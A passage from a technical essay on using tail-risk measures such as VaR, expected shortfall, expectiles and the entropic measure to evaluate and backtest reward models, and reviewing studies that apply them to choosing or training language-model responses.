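Equivalently, the expectile x is a weighted average of the losses in which every rater with a loss above x counts τ/(1 − τ) times as much as every rater below it, or 19 times as much at τ = 95%. Response B's expectile is (4 × 19 × 10 + 96 × 1)/(4 × 19 + 96), or 4.98. C's is 3.04 and A's is 2, which gives the same ranking as ES. The scoring function is squared error with the same relative weights, 0.95 when the forecast is too low and 0.05 when it is too high.

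An expectile score is hard to explain. Unlike ES, it isn't the average loss of any identifiable set of raters. Its level also means something different from a VaR level. For a normal distribution, an expectile needs a level of 99.855% to match VaR at 99%.

Expectiles also lack comonotonic additivity, as Emmer and colleagues point out. Suppose the four people whom response B serves worst are among the ten whom C serves worst. The two expectiles sum to 8.01, but the pair's expectile is only 7.41, as though the two responses had harmed different people. ES gives the pair 12.2, the exact sum of 8.2 and 4. Emmer and colleagues saw too little evidence to justify replacing ES with expectiles everywhere. The case for replacing it looks even weaker for ratings, because a team has to explain its scores to people who aren't statisticians, and the joint penalty already allows training and comparison.

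EVaR is coherent and isn't an expectile, so it has no scoring function of its own either.

### Whether ES can be backtested

Backtesting means checking forecasts against outcomes the forecaster hadn't seen. Gneiting concluded that it was unclear how to assess and compare ES forecasts. Critics used his result to object to the Basel Committee's plan to adopt ES, arguing that supervisors couldn't backtest ES if it had no scoring function.

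Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that the argument confused two tasks. Supervisors had backtested VaR for years without a scoring function, by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. Acerbi and Székely proposed tests of ES that also use no scoring function. One test adds up the losses on days when the loss exceeded VaR and divides the sum by the total that the ES forecasts imply, which is n × (1 − α) × ES for n days with the same forecast. A ratio well above 1 indicates that the forecasts were too low.

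Ratings need a small correction here because so many of them are tied. With 1,000 ratings of response B and perfect forecasts, we expect 40 losses of 10, and the ratio is 400/(1,000 × 0.05 × 8.2), or 0.98 instead of 1. An older test, which averages the difference between the loss and the ES forecast over all exceedances, goes further wrong. It should give zero but gives 1.8, so it would reject a perfect forecast. Counting only the part of each loss above VaR removes the error:

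excess ratio = sum of max(0, L − v) / [n × (1 − α) × (s − v)]

For B this is (40 × 9)/(1,000 × 0.05 × 7.2), which is exactly 1.

Emmer and colleagues suggest a cruder check that replaces ES with VaR at four levels and backtests each VaR by counting the ratings beyond it. For ES at 95%, the levels would be 95%, 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75%. B's four VaRs average 7.75, not far from its ES of 8.2.

Elicitability is needed to rank two models, but not to check whether one model's forecasts are correct. Nolde and Ziegel set out this distinction, which largely settled the dispute. The joint penalty makes ranking possible for ES.

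A reward model that ignores the text can pass the excess ratio test, but its average joint penalty is higher than that of a model that forecasts each kind of response correctly. Suppose half of all responses are like B and half are like C. Over the whole pool, 2% of losses are 10, 5% are 4 and 93% are 1, so the pool's VaR at 95% is 4 and its ES is 6.4. A reward model that gives every response those two numbers has an excess ratio of 1 and passes, even though it is useless for choosing between responses. Its average joint penalty is 1.86, compared with 1.75 for a model that forecasts the right values for B and C separately.

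*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) reports the same weakness in a simulation of 250 trading days. Returns depended on a signal that changed every day. When the bank's model left out the signal and the regulator's standard model included it, the usual tests tended to accept the bank's worse model.

One proposed test compares the average joint penalties of the bank's model and the standard model, then sorts the result into three zones. The bank's model is green if it is significantly better, red if it is significantly worse, and yellow if the difference is not significant. If only green counts as a pass, the burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the bank, just as a drug company has to show that its product works.

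### Setting capital by one measure and testing another

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current standard avoids the problem by having banks set capital with ES at 97.5% but backtest VaR. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare a one-day VaR at 99% with the results of the past 250 trading days. Each day on which the loss exceeds VaR counts as an exception.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
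|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The multiplier raises the bank's capital requirement, and in the red zone the supervisor may forbid the model. Under a separate test, any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, has to use the standardised approach instead of its own model.

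A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions a year. If exceptions are independent, it still has about an 11% chance of landing in amber or red. A model whose VaR is really at the 98% level has about a 44% chance of staying green, so one year of data is a poor way to tell good models from mediocre ones. The desk limits are even looser, at nearly five times the expected number of exceptions.

Like VaR, the count also ignores the size of losses beyond the VaR threshold, so a bank with an accurate VaR that badly understates those losses will stay in the green zone. Banks may run further statistical tests, but the multiplier depends on the number of exceptions. This is a defensible compromise for a regulator that needs a rule hundreds of banks can apply in the same way, but a developer with a spreadsheet of ratings has no reason to copy it.

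### Tests that can stop at any time

Most statistical tests assume that the sample size was fixed in advance. A team that checks the results every morning and stops on the first bad day will reject too many sound models. Recent work on backtesting expected shortfall (ES) replaces the usual test with a bet against the forecast, so the team can check results continuously.

For each new rating, we calculate an excess ratio, max(0, y − v)/[(1 − α) × (s − v)]. If VaR is right and ES isn't understated, the ratio's expected value is at most 1. We start with one unit of imaginary capital and stake a small share λ of it on each rating, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λ × ratio. If the forecast is sound, the capital isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often we check.

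Suppose a reward model forecasts a VaR of 1 and an ES of 5 for response B. A contented rater gives a ratio of 0 and an unhappy one gives 9/(0.05 × 4) = 45. With a stake of 2%, the capital shrinks by 2% after each contented rater and grows by 88% after each unhappy one. At the average growth rate, the capital reaches 20 after about 500 ratings. If the ES forecast had been 8.2, the ratio for an unhappy rater would be 25, and the average ratio over all raters would be exactly 1.

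The test needs the correct VaR. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that using an estimated VaR breaks the guarantee, because any error in it raises the expected ratio above 1. If the VaR forecast for response B is 4 and the ES forecast is the correct 8.2, the average ratio is 1.14, and the test will eventually reject a correct ES. For independent losses with a constant ES forecast, such as many people's ratings of one response, the paper's solution is to run the bet for every VaR that is plausible given a separate set of ratings and use the lowest capital.

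Counting losses above the ES forecast is no substitute, because it can miss a forecast that is too low. On response B, a forecast of 5 is too low, but only 4% of raters have a loss above 5. An adequate ES forecast allows up to 5%, so the count would not reveal the error.

The entropic measure is easier to test this way because it doesn't require a VaR forecast. If its forecast x isn't too low, exp(θ × (y − x)) averages at most 1, so it can serve as the ratio.

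The number of ratings a bet needs to detect a bad forecast depends on the error. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) simulated normally distributed losses at a level of 95%. When a forecaster halved both VaR and ES, 33 observations gave an 80% chance of detection. When the forecaster got VaR right but halved the gap between VaR and ES, the same chance of detection required 722 observations. Both figures use a rejection threshold of 3.5 instead of 20. The lower threshold has no strict guarantee, but in simulations of 1,000 normal losses it rejected correct forecasts 3.7% of the time.

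### A procedure for held-out raters

A developer should hold out people and not just ratings. If someone's other ratings were in the training data, the reward model may have learned that person's tastes, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy. The developer should record the model's VaR and ES forecasts for each response before anyone looks at the held-out ratings. Ideally, each held-out person supplies one rating. Otherwise, the developer has to calculate standard errors by resampling people.

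Suppose 1,000 such people each rate a response like B, and 40 of them give a loss of 10. Reward models P and Q both forecast a VaR of 1 for these responses, but P forecast an ES of 5 and Q forecast an ES of 8.2.

| Check at 95% | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Losses above the VaR forecast (at most 50 expected) | 40 | 40 |
| Excess ratio (1 expected) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Average joint penalty (lower is better) | 2.25 | 2.10 |

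The developer checks the exceedance count first because the other checks rely on a reasonable VaR. If the VaR forecasts are right, the chance of 63 or more exceedances in 1,000 is below 5%. A low count is only weak evidence that the forecasts are too high, because tied ratings can keep the share of losses above a correct VaR well under 5%. To catch that error, the developer also counts the losses at or above VaR, which should number at least about 50. That count is 1,000 for response B, and both models pass.

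The developer next checks the size of the losses beyond the forecast. When forecasts differ between responses, the developer divides the sum of the actual excesses by the sum of the predicted ones. P predicted a total of 200 points and the raters reported 360, a ratio of 1.8. The standard error of the ratio is about 0.28, so this is strong evidence that P understates the tail. There was no sign of this in the count of exceedances.

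The developer should repeat both checks on subsets chosen in advance, such as medical questions or the responses with the lowest predicted ES. Nolde and Ziegel use the same idea in their tests, which check whether anything known at the time of the forecast predicts its errors. The responses with the lowest predicted ES matter most if a system uses that score to pick its answers, because it will tend to pick responses whose tail risk the reward model has underestimated. Testing more subsets produces more false alarms, so each subset needs a stricter threshold.

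To choose between P and Q, the developer calculates both joint penalties for every rating, takes the difference, and divides the average difference by its standard error. The average difference is 0.145 in Q's favor, with a standard error of 0.087, which gives a ratio of 1.67. This is barely above the usual one-sided threshold of 1.64, even though Q's forecasts are perfect and P's ES is more than three points too low. With half as many raters, the result would probably have fallen in the yellow zone. In that case, if P were the reward model already in use, a team that required proof of improvement would have kept it, even though its excess ratio was already evidence against it. The developer should therefore run the check on size for every candidate, including the current model, before comparing them.

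## What tests on language models show

Several research teams have used tail measures to choose or train language model responses, and most report better worst cases than they got with the mean. But these worst cases are usually the worst prompts, or the worst of many answers to one prompt, so a model can improve on both and still serve the same 4% of people badly.

### Choosing among candidate answers

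DARC, the method from Zou and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and DARC returns one with a good entropic score. The most successful version, DARC-ε, keeps every answer whose entropic score is close to the best, then returns the one among them with the smallest standard deviation. The baseline returns the answer with the highest estimated mean.

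In the main human test, five people rated each answer from 0 to 10. The prompts came from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The table gives the results as losses.

| Selection method | Mean, all prompts | Worst 10% of all prompts | Mean, high-disagreement prompts | Worst 10% of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean (baseline) | 2.44 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 3.90 |
| Entropic score | 2.16 | 2.64 | 1.82 | 2.57 |
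| DARC-ε | 1.92 | 2.38 | 1.66 | 2.40 |

DARC-ε raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and the average for the worst 10% of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. When Zou and colleagues sorted the prompts by how much raters disagreed about the baseline's answer, the average gain rose from 0.1 points in the fifth with the least disagreement to 1.0 in the fifth with the most. Some of that trend may be chance, because one stray low rating of the baseline's answer both increases the disagreement and lowers the answer's average.

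In this test, the researchers averaged the five ratings of each answer and then looked for the tail over prompts. Model X, whose answers are all like response B, has a true average loss of 1.36 on every prompt, which is better than any figure in the table.

### Why the average improved too

DARC-ε improved the average, which is surprising because the baseline already selects for the average. If the baseline had used each candidate's true mean, no rule could have beaten it, so its estimates must have been wrong.

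A reward model probably selected the answers in the main test, although Zou and colleagues write that they used one set of raters to select answers and another to evaluate them. An appendix gives identical results for a version of DARC-ε that selects with a reward model. The candidate with the highest estimated reward is often one the reward model has overrated. DARC-ε avoids answers whose estimated rewards are unstable, and those answers are more likely to be overrated.

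Two other results support this explanation. On MT-Bench prompts, the reward model scored DARC-ε's answers slightly lower on average than the baseline's, but people rated them higher. Another method in the same test, which picks the highest-scoring answer from a random subset of the candidates, also raised the average human rating, from 7.56 to 7.79. This method ignores disagreement and only makes the choice depend less on which candidate the reward model scores highest.

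One example in the paper is a question about whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates the rights of Americans. The baseline chose a fierce attack on the agency, which five raters gave losses of 1, 9, 4, 5 and 6. DARC-ε chose a calmer legal explanation, which got losses of 3, 2, 2, 4 and 3. The loss rose by two points for the rater who liked the attack most and fell by seven for the rater who liked it least. The average loss also fell, from 5 to 2.8, so a rule that averaged these ratings would have made the same choice, and the example shows a mistake by the reward model more than it supports using a tail measure.

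The size of the gain is also uncertain. The main results imply an average improvement of 0.52 rating points, but a second analysis of human ratings, covering 500 prompts, puts it at 0.13.

### Rewording as a substitute for raters

When developers have no human ratings for each candidate answer, DARC uses a reward model to estimate how much people would disagree about it. A language model rewrites each answer about eight times without changing its meaning, facts or numbers. The reward model scores every version, and the standard deviation of those scores serves as the estimate.

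The stand-in works moderately well for finding contentious prompts. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match, but fell to 0.41 with controls for the answer's length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts with the highest human disagreement, 64 were also in the stand-in's top 100, compared with 20 expected by chance.

The variation in the reward model's scores did not always match the disagreement among raters. For a riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race, which has a single right answer, raters agreed about the response, but the scores changed a lot with the wording. Raters disagreed strongly about another response, which solved a probability problem but stopped just before the final number, yet the scores barely changed.

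Rewording would probably also fail to reveal the minority of raters who dislike response B. Suppose B recommends an insulin dose that is unsafe for diabetics. Every rewrite contains the same dose, so a reward model that has learned the majority's view will give them all similar, favourable scores.

The method is better at catching answers that score well because of their style. Zou and colleagues tested a version in which half the rewrites also removed flattery, padding and rigid formatting. On prompts chosen to test for these features, its average loss on the worst 10% was 2.65, compared with 3.13 for ordinary rewording and 4.17 for the baseline.

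DARC can also apply the entropic formula a second time, across several reward models, so that a low score from one model counts for more than it would in an average. With three reward models, DARC-ε beat the baseline on 296 of 500 prompts and lost on 36, but the same three models also judged the results. A developer with a separate reward model for each group of users could combine the groups' scores the same way, to get a result anywhere between their average and the lowest. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, because its three models did not represent different groups.

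### A limited test of ES against the entropic measure

Zou and colleagues also compare ES with the entropic measure as rules for choosing answers, again using reward model scores of reworded versions. Higher scores are better.

| Selection rule | Average reward | Average reward on the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.31 | 5.11 |
| ES | 5.73 | 5.16 |
| Entropic | 5.92 | 5.38 |
| DARC-ε | 6.18 | 5.51 |

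The entropic rule did better than ES in both columns, but ES was at a disadvantage. With only eight or nine versions of each answer, the worst 10% is a single score, so the ES rule compared answers only by their worst version, while the entropic rule used every version. The comparison didn't include VaR, and no people rated the answers.

### Guaranteed limits on toxicity

A developer may want a guarantee about the tail, not just a better average. Chen and colleagues' method provides such a guarantee for any language model, using a set of human ratings and an inexpensive automatic scorer.

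The developer samples many answers to each calibration prompt, has people rate how harmful they are, and runs the automatic scorer on the same answers. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, the developer keeps the answers that score below it and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. The developer then computes the ES of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error, which gives an upper estimate of the risk at that cut-off. The chosen cut-off is the loosest one where this estimate is within the limit both there and at every stricter cut-off.

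Once the model is in use, the system samples answers until one scores below the cut-off. If the calibration set is large and the margin is set for 95% confidence, there is at most about a 5% chance that the true ES exceeds the limit. The same procedure works for VaR and for other weighted averages of sorted losses. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, but the developer then has to use a stricter cut-off, so the system has to sample more answers. The guarantee no longer applies if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

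Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from a toxicity dataset, with 40 answers to each from LLaMA 2 7B. An existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, stood in for human raters, and biased copies of it served as the automatic scorer. The copies had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.78 with the original.

The researchers used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. They tried limits from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, at levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. On the test prompts, ES stayed within the limits and VaR was very close to them. The copies that agreed better with the original needed fewer samples. These results are good evidence that the statistics work, but they don't show how people would judge the filtered answers.

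If each rating is an average over several people, the guarantee doesn't protect a minority of those people. Response B's mean loss of 1.36 on a ten-point scale is 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that answered every prompt with a response like B would meet even the strictest limit in the experiments.

One solution is to replace each answer's average rating with its ES over raters. Response B's ES is 0.82, which would fail even the loosest limit. However, the guarantee would then apply to ES scores from panels of the size used in calibration, and scores from small panels tend to underestimate ES.

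### Training with different tail weights

DARC and Chen and colleagues' method select from a finished model's answers, whereas training can change the answers themselves. Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful while limiting the average cost of its answers. An answer's cost is an estimate of how harmful it is, made by a separate model trained on human judgements. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

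The RAD method sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the original model's answers, then compares the two lists rank by rank. The weighted total of the improvements must reach a set amount. Equal weights correspond to the mean, weight on only the worst ranks to ES, and weight concentrated around a single rank to VaR. The tail consists of the prompts and sampled answers that the cost model scores worst.

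The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, three times with each set of weights. Before this training, the cost model rated 55% of answers safe. The table's last two columns come from a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each model's answers with those of Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful help. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training rule | Answers judged safe by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
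|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, ES | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

By the cost model's scores, VaR did worst and ES did best, which fits the theory. Training on ES gave a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a better tail, as expected from a measure that leaves out everything before the cut-off. Training on VaR did not clearly improve even VaR itself. Both versions also scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, while the version with exponential weights scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

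The ranking was different when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The VaR version beat Safe RLHF by eight percentage points, while the ES version beat it by only four. But the VaR version's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about ten points on both tests. Three runs of one small model are too few to show which measure is best for training.

The exponential weights in this experiment depend on an answer's rank, while those of the entropic measure depend on the size of its loss. If response B's four worst losses fell from 10 to 4, those raters' share of the weight under the entropic measure at θ = 1 would fall from 99.7% to 46%. Their share under RAD's exponential weights would stay the same, so the good results for that version are only weak evidence for the entropic measure.

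RAD's condition also has a weakness, because it adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose a model's costs change from those of response A to those of response B. With equal weights, the 96% of cases that improve by one point contribute 0.96, and the 4% that get eight points worse subtract nothing. With ES weights at 95%, the one contented rater in B's tail still contributes an improvement of 0.2, although ES itself worsens from 2 to 8.2. Chittepu and colleagues write that the deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training. A developer should check that this has happened, especially in the tail.

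### A model with an adjustable tail

Training on ES normally requires the developer to fix the level in advance. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the size of the tail as an input. A developer could then set a narrow tail for a medical service and a wide one for a creative writing tool. Their tail is the worst answers the model might give to one prompt, and they average its ES over prompts.

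The training uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. A second network, trained together with the language model, predicts the cut-off for each prompt and tail size. The researchers trained on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested the sizes in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The next table shows the average harm score of its answers on a safety task, where lower is better.

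| Training | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Fixed tail of 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Fixed tail of 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Adjustable tail | −8.54 | −9.19 |
| A separate model for each size | −8.58 | −9.21 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each tail size. Stating the desired tail size in an untrained model's prompt had much less effect and gave a cost of −0.98 for the worst 20%.

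The fixed models show that training on nearly the whole distribution can leave a much worse tail. On this task, training on the worst 10% gave better results even for the worst 80%, so using a narrow tail had no visible disadvantage. It did have a disadvantage when the task was to write positive film reviews. For the worst 80% of reviews, the average probability a classifier gave to a review being positive was 0.79 with the model trained on the worst 10% and 0.89 with the model trained on the worst 90%.

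Reward and cost models produced all these scores. Liu and colleagues also used a large language model as a second judge, which rated the adjustable model about as safe as the separate models. They acknowledge that the lack of human evaluation is a limitation.

A developer can't use this setting to choose how small a minority of people to protect, because the cost model gives each answer a single score.

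### Reward models that predict a spread

Training can protect a minority of raters only if the reward model predicts more than the average rating. An earlier approach, distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024), represents the reward for each response as a distribution instead of a single number. A developer can then choose responses by a low percentile of the predicted reward, which is VaR applied to satisfaction instead of loss.

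The bell-curve reward model from Fang and colleagues belongs to the same family. It gets each response's mean and spread from two extra labels, one for a low quality threshold and one for a high threshold.

Suppose 84% of raters give a response a loss below 6, and 16% give it a loss below 2. If the losses follow a bell curve, 6 is one standard deviation above the mean and 2 is one standard deviation below it, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

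The same calculation fails for response B. The contented 96% of its raters have a loss of 1, so the share below both bars is 96%. Both bars therefore have the same position on the bell curve. The formula divides the distance between the bars by the difference between their positions, which is zero, so no bell curve fits.

Fang and colleagues report that their model outperforms other reward models on four datasets in which preferences diverge, both at predicting preferences and when used for training and selecting responses. But existing datasets rarely contain the extra labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and AI judges. The spread that their model learns may therefore partly reflect those generated labels rather than disagreement among people.

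### What a direct comparison would require

None of these studies compares VaR, ES and the entropic measure over the same human raters. The DARC experiment's panels of five were too small to distinguish VaR from ES at 95%. Jiang and colleagues used 25 annotators per item, which would be just enough, but 36% of panels that size would include nobody from a 4% minority.

A fair test would also need several candidate answers to each prompt and two separate panels of raters. Researchers would use the first panel's ratings to choose an answer under each measure, and the second panel's ratings to check how well that answer serves people. They would have to report the mean and all three tail scores for every chosen answer, because each rule has an advantage on its own measure. If they recorded raters' traits, they could also test a rule that chooses the answer whose worst-served group has the lowest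 average loss.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of raters. In the ATF example, the mean and all three tail measures rank the same answer first, so a thousand such prompts would not show which measure is better. The test needs prompts for which some answers please most people but badly fail a few, and some of those few must be among the raters.
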